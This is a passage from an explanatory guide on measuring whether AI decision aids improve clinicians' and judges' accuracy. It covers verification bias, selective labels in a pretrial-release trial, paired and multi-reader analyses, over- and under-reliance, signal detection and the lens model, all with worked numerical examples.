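A reference standard can depend on the decisions it is supposed to check. Doctors usually take a biopsy only when someone finds a scan suspicious. Suppose each arm of a trial contains 50 cancers, and doctors send 30 of them for biopsy without the system and 40 with it. If the evaluator counts only patients who had a biopsy, the doctors appear to have missed no cancers in either arm, and the comparison doesn't show the system's benefit. FDA calls this verification bias. Evaluators usually address it by following up the patients who had no biopsy. In the ultrasound cases that Barinov and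 colleagues used, a lesion that had raised little suspicion counted as benign only after a year's follow-up.

Another remedy is to have experts judge every case, regardless of what the reader decided. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* uses the average opinion of five radiologists. Accuracy then means agreement with those experts. If a system was trained on the opinions of similar experts, readers who follow it will score better even in cases where the experts are wrong.

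Neither remedy works for bail. When a judge requires cash bail, we can't observe what the defendant would have done if released without it, and no panel of experts can supply that outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

### The pretrial-release experiment

With the framework of Ben-Michael and colleagues (final version, September 2025), an evaluator can compare the decisions of the human alone, the human with the AI's recommendation, and the AI alone by randomising only whether the decision-maker sees the advice. The errors are again needless demands for cash bail (false positives) and releases followed by a new arrest (false negatives), but the method also works for other outcomes, such as failing to appear in court.

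The framework rests on four assumptions:

- The recommendation affects the arrestee only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge mentioned a high risk score in court and the arrestee behaved differently as a result.
- Whether the judge sees the recommendation is unrelated to the case, apart from recorded features for which the evaluator can adjust. Randomisation guarantees this.
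- Every type of case has some chance of coming with the recommendation and some chance of coming without it. Randomisation guarantees this too.
- Showing or withholding the recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in other cases.

The framework assumes nothing about how the judge decides. The judge may rely on things that are not in the data, such as the arrestee's manner in court.

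An invented example with 1,000 cases in each arm shows how the method copes with the missing outcomes:

| What happened | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, then arrested for a new crime | 150 | 155 |
| Released without cash bail, no new arrest | 550 | 565 |
| Cash bail, so nobody knows what would have happened without it | 300 | 280 |

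With the recommendation, the judge makes five more false negatives per 1,000 cases. The judge also releases 15 more people who do not offend. Randomisation gives both arms about the same number of such people, so 15 fewer must have faced cash bail needlessly. Total errors fall by 10 per 1,000, or one percentage point. With *w* again as the relative harm of a false positive, the change in total harm is 5 − 15*w* per 1,000 cases, so the recommendation helps if *w* is more than a third.

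An evaluator can score each case 1 if the judge released someone who was then arrested, −*w* if the judge released someone who was not, and 0 if the judge demanded cash bail. The difference between the two arms' average scores is the change in the weighted error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator that adjusts for the features of each case.

The algorithm never decided cases by itself, so the evaluator can only find a range for the difference between its errors and the judge's. Where the two agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference. Suppose the judge, working alone, released 200 people for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and 40 of them were then arrested. The algorithm would have been right about those 40 and wrong about the other 160, which is 120 more errors than the judge made. In another 80 cases,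 the judge demanded cash bail and the algorithm recommended release. Nobody knows whether these people would have been arrested if released, so the algorithm could have made anywhere from 80 fewer errors than the judge to 80 more. Over all 1,000 cases, it would have made between 40 and 200 more errors, so the judge does better at both ends of the range. The full method can narrow such a range by combining evidence from both arms.

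In the actual data, 25% of the 1,891 cases ended in an arrest for a new crime. The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, and the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision in those cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). So the advice influenced the judge, but the error rate did not change significantly. An evaluator who had measured only how often the judge followed the advice could have mistaken this influence for a benefit.

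Whether the judge alone did better than the algorithm alone depends on the relative harm of two errors: needless cash bail and a release that ends in a new arrest. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly better if needless cash bail does at least 1.78 times the harm of such a release. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same information about each arrestee to Llama 3, an older language model. Its recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions. They also looked for the types of case in which showing the algorithm's recommendation to the judge would help. These cases were rare and had high risk scores and a warning of violence. Showing the recommendation only in these cases would lower the error rate by about one percentage point.

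Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration because they had data on only about 40% of the cases in the trial. Their definition of an error also counts demanding cash bail as correct when someone would commit a crime with or without it, even though the bail does not prevent the crime. They assume that one case does not affect another, which is doubtful for any decision-maker who learns from advice. They analysed only first arrests to make this assumption more credible, but a judge who has seen hundreds of recommendations may still apply what they learned to cases that come without one.

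### Why before-and-after comparisons are weakest

Many organisations can only compare error rates from before and after a system arrived, so anything else that changed in the meantime may explain the difference. Suppose that of the clinician's 1,000 cases before the system arrived, 400 were hard, with an error rate of 35%, and 600 were easy, with an error rate of 10%. The clinician made 140 + 60 = 200 errors. If only 120 of the next 1,000 cases are hard, the same clinician will make 42 + 88 = 130 errors without any help. The error rate falls from 20% to 13% because fewer cases are hard.

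A system can also change the cases that come later. In AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS*, a report on studies of software for breast screening, the researcher Nishikawa explains why counts of detected cancers mislead. Suppose 100 cancers become visible to an unaided radiologist each year, and the software reveals 20 of them one year earlier. In the first year with the software, the clinic finds 120 cancers, made up of the usual 100 and 20 from the next year. In the second year, it finds the remaining 80 and another 20 early, so the total returns to 100. An evaluator who compares the second year with the year before the software was introduced will conclude that the software does nothing, although it still finds 20 cancers early each year. Nishikawa recommends looking at the size and stage of the cancers instead.

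If randomisation is impossible, an evaluator can at least compare the change in errors at the clinic that adopted the system with the change over the same months at similar clinics that did not. This removes the effect of anything that happened at all the clinics, such as a new national guideline, but not of anything else that happened only at the adopting clinic.

### The paired analysis of the 1,000 cases

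The clinician in the running example decided the same 1,000 cases alone and later with the system, so a change in the patients cannot explain the fall in errors. The evaluator can match the two answers to each case:

| | Right with the system | Wrong with the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The clinician corrected 110 errors and made 40 new ones, a net gain of 70. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only these 150 cases. If the error rate had not really changed, they would split about evenly, like 150 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is

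*z* = (110 − 40) ÷ √(110 + 40) = 70 ÷ 12.2 ≈ 5.7

Chance alone would produce a *z* this far from zero less than once in ten million times. The size of the gain matters more than the test. It is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(110 + 40 − 70² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 points

The 95% interval is therefore 7 ± 1.96 × 1.2, or roughly 4.6 to 9.4 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 cases and the same error rates, it would have been about 3.8 to 10.2 points. Pairing narrows the interval because a case that is hard for the clinician alone tends to be hard with the system too.

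The evaluator needs the record of each case for this calculation, since the two error rates are not enough. If the clinician had corrected all 200 original errors and made 130 new ones, the rates would still be 20% and 13%, but the interval would be about 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

Not all of the 150 changes are due to the system. People often change their minds when they see a case again. The three radiologists in the ultrasound experiment rated 50 cases a second time without advice after four weeks. The agreement between each radiologist's two sets of ratings was only 0.53 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking both times. Such changes of mind add to both the 110 and the 40 but should roughly cancel in the net gain. (The next section divides the errors by whether the system was right.)

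The analysis supports the claim that, on cases like these, this clinician makes fewer errors with this system than before it was introduced. The interval accounts for chance variation in which 1,000 cases came up, but not for differences between clinicians, software versions or hospitals' patient populations. The analysis also does not show that the advice caused the whole reduction in errors, because the clinician handled all the unaided cases first and may have changed since.

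### From one reader to many

A study needs to test more than one clinician to support a claim about clinicians in general. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several clinicians, called readers, each judge a set of cases with and without the system. The FDA recommends this approach for testing software that marks scans, and notes that a given number of cases yields the most statistical power when every reader reads every case.

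The readers are a sample of clinicians and the cases are a sample of patients, so the result depends on luck in both. A single clinician who reads 1,000 cases may be unusually good at using the system. A thousand clinicians who all read one case may happen to get a case in which the advice is excellent. Adding cases does nothing about an unusual clinician, and adding clinicians does nothing about an unusual case. For *R* readers who each read the same *C* cases, the variance of the average gain is roughly

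*V*(readers) ÷ *R* + *V*(cases) ÷ *C* + *V*(rest) ÷ (*R* × *C*)

*V*(readers) is how much the true gain varies between readers, and *V*(cases) is how much it varies between cases. *V*(rest) covers everything particular to one reader on one case, including the reader's inconsistency. Increasing *C* does not change *V*(readers) ÷ *R*.

Suppose five clinicians each read the 1,000 cases alone and with the system, and their error rates fall by 1, 4, 6, 10 and 14 points. The average is again 7. If an evaluator treats the results as 5,000 independent pairs of answers, the interval is about 5.9 to 8.1, assuming each clinician changes as many answers as the clinician in the example. But that interval applies only to these five people. If they are treated as a sample of clinicians, the interval is about 0.7 to 13.3, and slightly wider after allowing for all five having read the same cases. The system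 probably helps the average clinician, but this study can't show whether it helps a little or a lot.

Small groups of readers are normal. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 studies, found a median of six readers, and 35 studies had fewer than ten. In 34 studies, the researchers selected cases by criteria other than the disease itself, for instance to include more difficult ones.

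The FDA accepts test sets with extra diseased or difficult cases, because a study of a rare disease would otherwise need very many patients. But it advises against choosing cases according to how the software performs on them. It also recommends using readers who resemble the intended users, and confidence intervals that reflect variation among both readers and cases. For software meant as a second reader, it mentions two clinicians who both read each case as another possible comparison. A comparison with one unaided reader cannot show whether a second clinician would catch as many errors as the software does.

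These recommendations date from September 2022 and remain FDA's current guidance. They are not binding, but makers of radiology software still have to take them seriously. In April 2026, the agency refused to exempt several types of this software from review before sale, partly because it was concerned about how much their performance varies (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*).

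Even a large reader study takes place outside the clinic, so the readers know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. They may also guess that the test set contains more disease than usual. Either can change how carefully they look and how readily they report disease. A randomised trial in the clinic avoids both problems, but for a rare disease it may need more patients than researchers can recruit.

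## How to break down the error rate of the pair

When working with the system, the clinician in the running example corrected 110 errors and made 40 new ones. To find out how the advice contributed, an evaluator can sort the 1,000 cases by whether the system's recommendation was right and count the clinician's errors in each group.

### Cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong

The team error rate is a weighted average of the person's error rates in the two groups:

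team error rate = (1 − *e*) × *u* + *e* × *o*

Here *e* is the system-alone error rate, *u* is the person's error rate with the system when its recommendation is right, and *o* is the same rate when its recommendation is wrong. In the example, *e* is 10%. The clinician makes 54 errors in the 900 cases the system gets right, so *u* is 6%, and 76 errors in the 100 cases it gets wrong, so *o* is 76%:

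0.90 × 0.06 + 0.10 × 0.76 = 0.054 + 0.076 = 0.13

This is only arithmetic and holds in any study. It becomes informative when the evaluator adds the errors the clinician made alone on the same cases:

| | Cases | Errors alone | Errors with the system | Errors if the clinician had copied the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 900 | 150 (16.7%) | 54 (6%) | 0 |
| System wrong | 100 | 50 (50%) | 76 (76%) | 100 |
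| All cases | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 130 (13%) | 100 (10%) |

The clinician makes 96 fewer errors where the system is right and 26 more where it is wrong. Total errors fall by 70 because the system is right nine times as often as it is wrong. But patients whose cases the system gets wrong used to have an even chance of a correct diagnosis and now have about one chance in four. If most of those patients were children, the clinic's average error rate would have improved while the care of children got worse.

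Without the unaided figures, *u* and *o* are easy to misread. Cases that are hard for a system are often hard for people too, and this clinician, working alone, got half of the system's 100 error cases wrong. An *o* of 76% therefore exaggerates how readily the clinician accepts wrong advice. If the clinician had got 90 of the 100 wrong alone, the same 76% would be an improvement. A *u* of 6% would be a decline if the clinician's unaided error rate in the other 900 cases had been 4%. The overall unaided rate of 20% can't be used for either comparison because it combines the two groups.

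Ideally, the unaided and aided answers would come from the same period, because the clinician's own skill may have changed after the system was introduced.

The formula also gives a rough forecast of how a change of software would affect the pair's error rate. If *u* and *o* stay the same, that rate is 0.06 + 0.70*e*, so a new version that is wrong in 20% of cases would bring the pair back to 20%, where the clinician started. The forecast is rough because people may notice that the new version is worse, and its mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

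### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Under-reliance means staying wrong when the system has given the right answer. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, in a case the person would have got right alone. To count them, an evaluator needs the person's own answer, the advice and the final answer for each case. Suppose the clinic's records look like this:

| Clinician alone | System | Cases | Final errors | What the errors are |
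|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 44 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 30 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 46 | Neither had the right answer |
| Right | Right | 750 | 10 | The clinician dropped an answer that the system supported |

The same clinician relies on the system too much in some cases and too little in others. A warning to be more sceptical would probably reduce the 30 errors from relying too much and increase the 44 from relying too little. Neither a warning nor encouragement would do much about the 46. Reducing those would require a better system or better evidence about the patient.

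An evaluator who has only *u*, *o* and the unaided rates cannot fill in this table but can still recognise some broad patterns. These are the totals the clinician would reach under several of them:

| *u* (16.7% alone) | *o* (50% alone) | Total errors | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 50% | 200 | Ignores the system |
| 0% | 100% | 100 | Copies the system |
| 6% | 76% | 130 | Takes much of the good advice and much of the bad |
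| 6% | 50% | 104 | Takes the good advice and loses nothing to the bad |
| 3% | 50% | 77 | The same, but takes more of the good advice |

A clinician who makes 104 errors shows no net over-reliance at all, yet still does slightly worse than the system alone.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers sometimes reach opposite conclusions from the same data about whether a person relied on the system too little or too much. If the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the system alone, the person seems to have relied on the system too little. Yet when researchers count individual mistakes, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting bad advice. Guo and colleagues propose comparing, across all the cases in which the person and the system disagree, how often the person ends up with the system's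 answer and how often it would have been best to do so.

In the example, the clinician and the system disagree in 200 cases. The clinician follows the system in 136 of them (68%), including 106 where it is right and 30 where it is wrong. The system is right in 150 of the 200 (75%), so a clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would follow it in 75% of disagreements. One who could not tell at all should follow it every time, since it is usually right. By either standard, this clinician follows the system too rarely overall, despite the 30 cases of over-reliance.

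Guo and colleagues then separate the errors that come from following advice too often or too rarely from those that come from following it in the wrong cases. A clinician who chose perfectly in every disagreement would make only the 50 errors that both parties make. One who followed the system in only 136 disagreements, all of them cases where it was right, would reject 14 correct recommendations and make 64 errors. The actual clinician makes 80 more errors than the perfect one, of which 14 come from following the system too rarely, 60 from following it in the wrong cases, and 6 from changes of mind where the two had agreed. Perfection is an unrealistic standard because some bad advice looks just like good advice, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a less demanding benchmark that allows for this.

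### When the pair does better than both

For the pair to do better than the system, the person must catch more of the system's errors than he or she adds:

*e* × (1 − *o*) > (1 − *e*) × *u*

The clinician catches 24 of the system's errors and adds 54 new ones. With the same *u*, the clinician would have to catch at least 55 to reduce the total. The condition becomes harder to meet as systems improve. If a system is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 cases, a clinician who catches all 20 still increases the number of errors if they wrongly overrule the system in more than 20 of the other 980.

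The pair's error rate also depends on how often the clinician and the system are wrong on the same cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 20% × 10% of cases, or 20 in 1,000. In the example both are wrong in 50, which leaves fewer system errors for the clinician to catch. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on this overlap and concludes that they can be surprisingly strict. On a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not meet them, and prompts intended to make a model's errors differ from people's helped little.

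Early experiments on AI explanations left little room for complementarity, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. The pair was also more accurate than either alone on the other two tasks.

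This showed that complementarity is possible, though on cases selected so that it could occur. The law test had only 20 questions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) re-analysed the data, treating the questions as a sample of all such questions, and still found complementarity for the reviews but not for the law test.

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs on average did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, as in the running example, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Pairs also did worse than the better of the two when choosing between fixed options (−0.27), but perhaps not when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, from only 34 effect sizes and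 not clearly different from zero). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results mostly concern advisory systems.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The pair did better than the person alone by 0.53 and worse than the better of the two by 0.35, so the pattern also holds for generative AI. Only 171 of the effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone, so the others cannot show whether the pair did better than the AI would have by itself. The researchers checked their agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Individual studies can still show the opposite pattern, as *AI, Take the Wheel* did with its quiz teams.

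*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most reported benefits for the pair, but that the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently. An evaluator reading such a study should check whether "benefit" means that the pair did better than the clinician alone or better than both the clinician and the system working separately.

Luck also makes complementarity slightly harder to find when the person and the system are about equally good. Whichever has the higher measured score was probably somewhat lucky, so comparing the pair with "the better of the two" holds it to a slightly too high standard. In the running example, the gap between 20% and 10% is too large for this to matter.

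### Discrimination and threshold

A system can also change how readily a person reports disease without changing how well that person tells sick patients from healthy ones. Software that keeps marking suspicious spots may lead a radiologist to report disease more often, both when it is present and when it is not. This alone can raise or lower the error rate, depending on the mix of cases.

Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that each case gives the person some amount of evidence for "yes". Positive cases give more on average than negative ones, but the two groups overlap, so the person has to set a threshold and says yes to everything above it. Discrimination, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If the evidence is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups,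 then

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive cases in which the person says yes, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative cases in which the person says yes. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.80) is 0.84.

Take a reader, separate from the clinician in the running example, with 80% hits and 20% false alarms. Discrimination is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. With a new system the same reader has 90% hits and 34% false alarms, which gives 1.28 − (−0.41), or about 1.69. Discrimination has hardly changed, and the reader has simply lowered the threshold. The effect on errors depends on how many of the cases are positive:

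| Positive cases | Threshold | Missed, per 1,000 cases | False alarms, per 1,000 cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Original | 150 | 50 | 20% |
| 75% | Lower | 75 | 85 | 16% |
| 25% | Original | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 25% | Lower | 25 | 255 | 28% |

In the set with 75% positive cases, the error rate falls by a fifth even though the reader is no better at telling positive cases from negative ones. In an ordinary clinic, where perhaps a quarter of patients have the disease, the same tendency to call more cases positive would raise the error rate to 28%. An evaluator who tested the system on a set with extra diseased cases and reported only the error rate would mislead the clinic.

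The theory also implies that changing the threshold can reduce errors only so far. With a *d*′ of 1.68 and 75% positive cases, no threshold gives an error rate below about 15.7%. A fall from 20% to 13% in that set would therefore mean that discrimination had improved, if the assumption of equal spread is roughly right.

Whether the lower threshold is an improvement also depends on how much harm each type of error does. In the set with 75% positive cases, the lower threshold prevents 75 misses and causes 35 more false alarms. If *w* is again the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss, the change helps when 35*w* is less than 75, or *w* is below about 2.1. If a false alarm leads to dangerous surgery and a miss only to a short delay, the lower threshold may do more harm even though it reduces the error rate. In the set with 25% positive cases, it prevents 25 misses and causes 105 more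 false alarms. The error rate rises, but the change is still worthwhile if a miss does more than 4.2 times the harm of a false alarm, which may well be true for a treatable cancer.

One hit rate and one false alarm rate are not enough to test the assumption of equal spread. To test it, evaluators can ask readers to rate their confidence in each answer and use the ratings to trace an ROC curve, which shows the hit rate at every false alarm rate. A higher *d*′ measured with the system on the screen is still a result for the person and system together.

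### Skill in using the system

The same theory can describe how well a person judges advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. Switching to correct advice counts as a hit, and switching to incorrect advice counts as a false alarm. The clinician in the example has 106 hits out of 150 (71%) and 30 false alarms out of 50 (60%), which gives a *d*′ of about 0.29. Deciding by coin toss would give a *d*′ of zero. The clinician therefore follows advice readily, but only slightly more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

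This result is uncertain even with 1,000 cases. The difference between 71% and 60% has a 95% interval of about −5 to 26 percentage points, which is wide because only 50 cases combined bad advice with a correct first answer. A study of 100 cases would have about five. An evaluator can include more cases with bad advice, but people who see it often may become warier than they would be in the clinic.

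Berger and colleagues applied their method to ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed and was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They were much more reluctant to switch than the clinician in the example, and under-reliance hurt their performance more than over-reliance did.

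Berger and colleagues suggest replacing advice with independent answers from a person and the AI. If the two disagree, a second person decides. This did better than giving people advice in all ten data sets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain may come from the additional human opinion.

Many researchers use two related measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced:

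- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. In the example it is 106 ÷ 150, or 71%.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person stays right, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. In the example it is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

Both require the person to answer before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that without a first answer, an evaluator cannot tell whether someone who agrees with correct advice judged it well or already had the same answer in mind. The drawback, as in any sequential design, is that people may stick to their first answer.

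AI reliance and self-reliance should be read together, because somebody who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and somebody who never does scores the reverse. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was right half the time. Without explanations, AI reliance was 29.6% and self-reliance 71.9%. People therefore gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice. The high self-reliance came mostly from reluctance to change their minds, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

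When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, AI reliance rose to 38.9% and self-reliance stayed about the same, at 69.5%. That looks like a small gain in judgement, but the pair still did not do significantly better than people alone.

Most other evidence on explanations is less encouraging. Bansal and colleagues found that, for beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the formula, *u* fell and *o* rose, and the total hardly changed. They had hoped explanations would help people spot the AI's mistakes, but that happened only with book reviews, perhaps because most people found the mistakes there easy to see.

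Guo and colleagues re-analysed the law questions and found that people followed the AI slightly too often, but that this hurt their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance much more. An explanation would therefore have had to show people which answers to doubt, because making them trust the AI a little less would not have solved the problem.

Later experiments have found similar trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance, compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance, compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of cases in which people relied on advice appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers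 found no evidence, however, that explanations had a different effect on following when the advice was right than when it was wrong. If most advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise such a score. (A fact-checking experiment by Google DeepMind, described in the next section, tested what happens when people see evidence instead.)

People may need feedback to make use of explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair outperformed its better member by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations alone, the pair did worse than its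 better member by 0.31. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Plausibly, though, people who never learn when the system was wrong don't get better at noticing its errors.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure any of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found three competing views of what it is. Twenty of the studies used novices, so their figures may be a poor guide to experienced doctors. A clinic can avoid much of the confusion by publishing the counts for all four combinations of the clinician's first answer and the advice. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

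### Ability alone and ability with the system

All these measures depend on which cases a person happens to see. To compare people who answered different questions, Riedl and Weidmann use a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI:

chance of being right alone = *L*(θ − β)

chance of being right with AI = *L*(κ − β − γ)

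Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ is their ability with AI, β is the difficulty of the question for people working alone, and γ is the change in difficulty when they have AI. The function *L* turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73%.

They fitted the model to 11,008 answers from 667 people, who each answered a few questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning alone and then others in conversation with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, two language models that are now old. The model with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted answers better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34, so the people who did best alone were often not the people who did best with AI. The correlation was 0.64 in a subgroup who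 had answered six questions alone, which gives a better measure of ability alone. The two abilities may therefore overlap more than a correlation of 0.34 implies, but even then a good part of the ability to work with AI is unrelated to ability alone.

κ should not be read as pure skill in using the system, because a person who knows more physics will also do better at physics with AI. Riedl and Weidmann therefore also estimate the part of κ that θ does not predict. This part was worth more on questions the AI tended to get right, which suggests that it consists largely of getting good answers out of the AI and recognising them. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew or needed to know also did better with it, but not clearly better alone. As Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge, such messages may simply be better prompts.

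Conversation may also change the pattern in the running example. On questions the AI could not solve alone, people who talked to it still did better than people without it. In the older data from Bansal and colleagues, people who received fixed advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. One reason for the difference may be that a good prompt can lead a chatbot to an answer it would not otherwise give. An evaluator who applies the formula to a chatbot should therefore sort cases by what it told each user, not by how it did when tested alone.

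The re-analysis of the fixed-advice data also showed that people differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. A clinician who defers a lot will look excellent with a good system and poor with a bad one. Tracking both deference and judgement over time would take far more unaided answers than most studies collect. Riedl and Weidmann had only three from most participants, so they could describe the group but declined to rank individuals.

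## How to tell whether better advice or better evidence produced the gain

The clinician in the running example made 70 fewer errors once the system was in use. Many systems show test results, such as an earlier scan or a blood result, as well as recommendations. Suppose this one shows the relevant results beside each recommendation. The hospital may want to know which of the two helped. If it was mostly the test results, the hospital could perhaps display them without paying for recommendations. If it was mostly the recommendations, the gain depends on how good the next version of the software is.

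### Advice is also evidence

Better advice and better evidence are hard to separate because a recommendation is also evidence. If a system is right in 90% of cases, its "yes" is a reason to believe the answer is yes, just as a positive blood test is a reason to believe a patient has the disease. How much a rational person should adjust their belief depends on how reliable the system is and how sure they already were.

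*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which advice helps a great deal. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not, and their mistakes are independent. If the doctor flags a patient and the AI's opinion is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the AI flags the patient too, the chance rises to 83.1%. The AI's opinion has the same effect as a second test, even though it tells the doctor nothing about the patient's body.

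The important difference for measurement is that advice requires a person to judge the adviser, while evidence requires them to judge the case. A clinician who reads "pneumonia, 85%" needs to know how often the system is right about patients like this one. A clinician who reads that the white-cell count is high needs to know what that means for this patient. An evaluator can classify an item on the screen as evidence if someone who believed it completely would still have to work out the answer, and as advice if they would have nothing left to decide.

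Advice and evidence call for different records. For advice, an evaluator can mark each recommendation right or wrong and count how often the clinician followed the wrong ones. Evidence such as a test result can be accurate and still mislead, so the evaluator has to ask what a very good reader would have concluded from it. A clinician who learns which recommendations to doubt can use that knowledge only with that system, but one who learns to read a blood count can use it anywhere.

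Some material is partly advice and partly evidence. A system that picks three results out of forty points the person towards a diagnosis, even if it never names one. An evaluator should therefore report exactly what was on the screen and how the system selected it.

### How better material raises accuracy without changing the person

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a person as seeing the truth through a lens of cues, each only partly reliable. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kenneth Hammond applied the idea to clinical work in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their answers to an inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' measured IQs was 0.47.

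A correlation like this does not show whether the cues or the psychologists were the limiting factor. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists a more extreme case. Three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and the correlation between their judgements and how long the patients lived was −0.001. The slides may have contained almost no information about survival, or the pathologists may have used the information badly.

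The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, separates these possibilities:

*r* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

To use it, an evaluator fits two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the truth and the other predicts the person's judgements.

- *r*, achievement, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth.
- *R*ₑ, predictability, is the correlation between the truth and the formula that predicts it. It measures how much the cues reveal, and the evaluator can calculate it without the person.
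- *R*ₛ, consistency, is the correlation between the person's judgements and the formula that predicts them. It is low if the person treats similar cases differently from day to day.
- *G*, matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the person gives each cue about the importance it deserves.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the person picks up something useful that the formulas miss, such as a cue nobody recorded.

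The equation has two terms because the truth and the judgements each consist of a part predicted from the cues and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so the predicted parts and the remainders contribute to *r* separately. If the truth and the judgements both have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ, and the square roots in the equation are the standard deviations of the remainders.

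Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average *C* of only 0.08 and leave it out of their own analysis. With *C* = 0, suppose a clinician has *G* = 0.9 and *R*ₛ = 0.8, and the hospital adds test results that raise *R*ₑ from 0.6 to 0.8:

| | *G* | *R*ₛ | *R*ₑ | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Better material, same use of it | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
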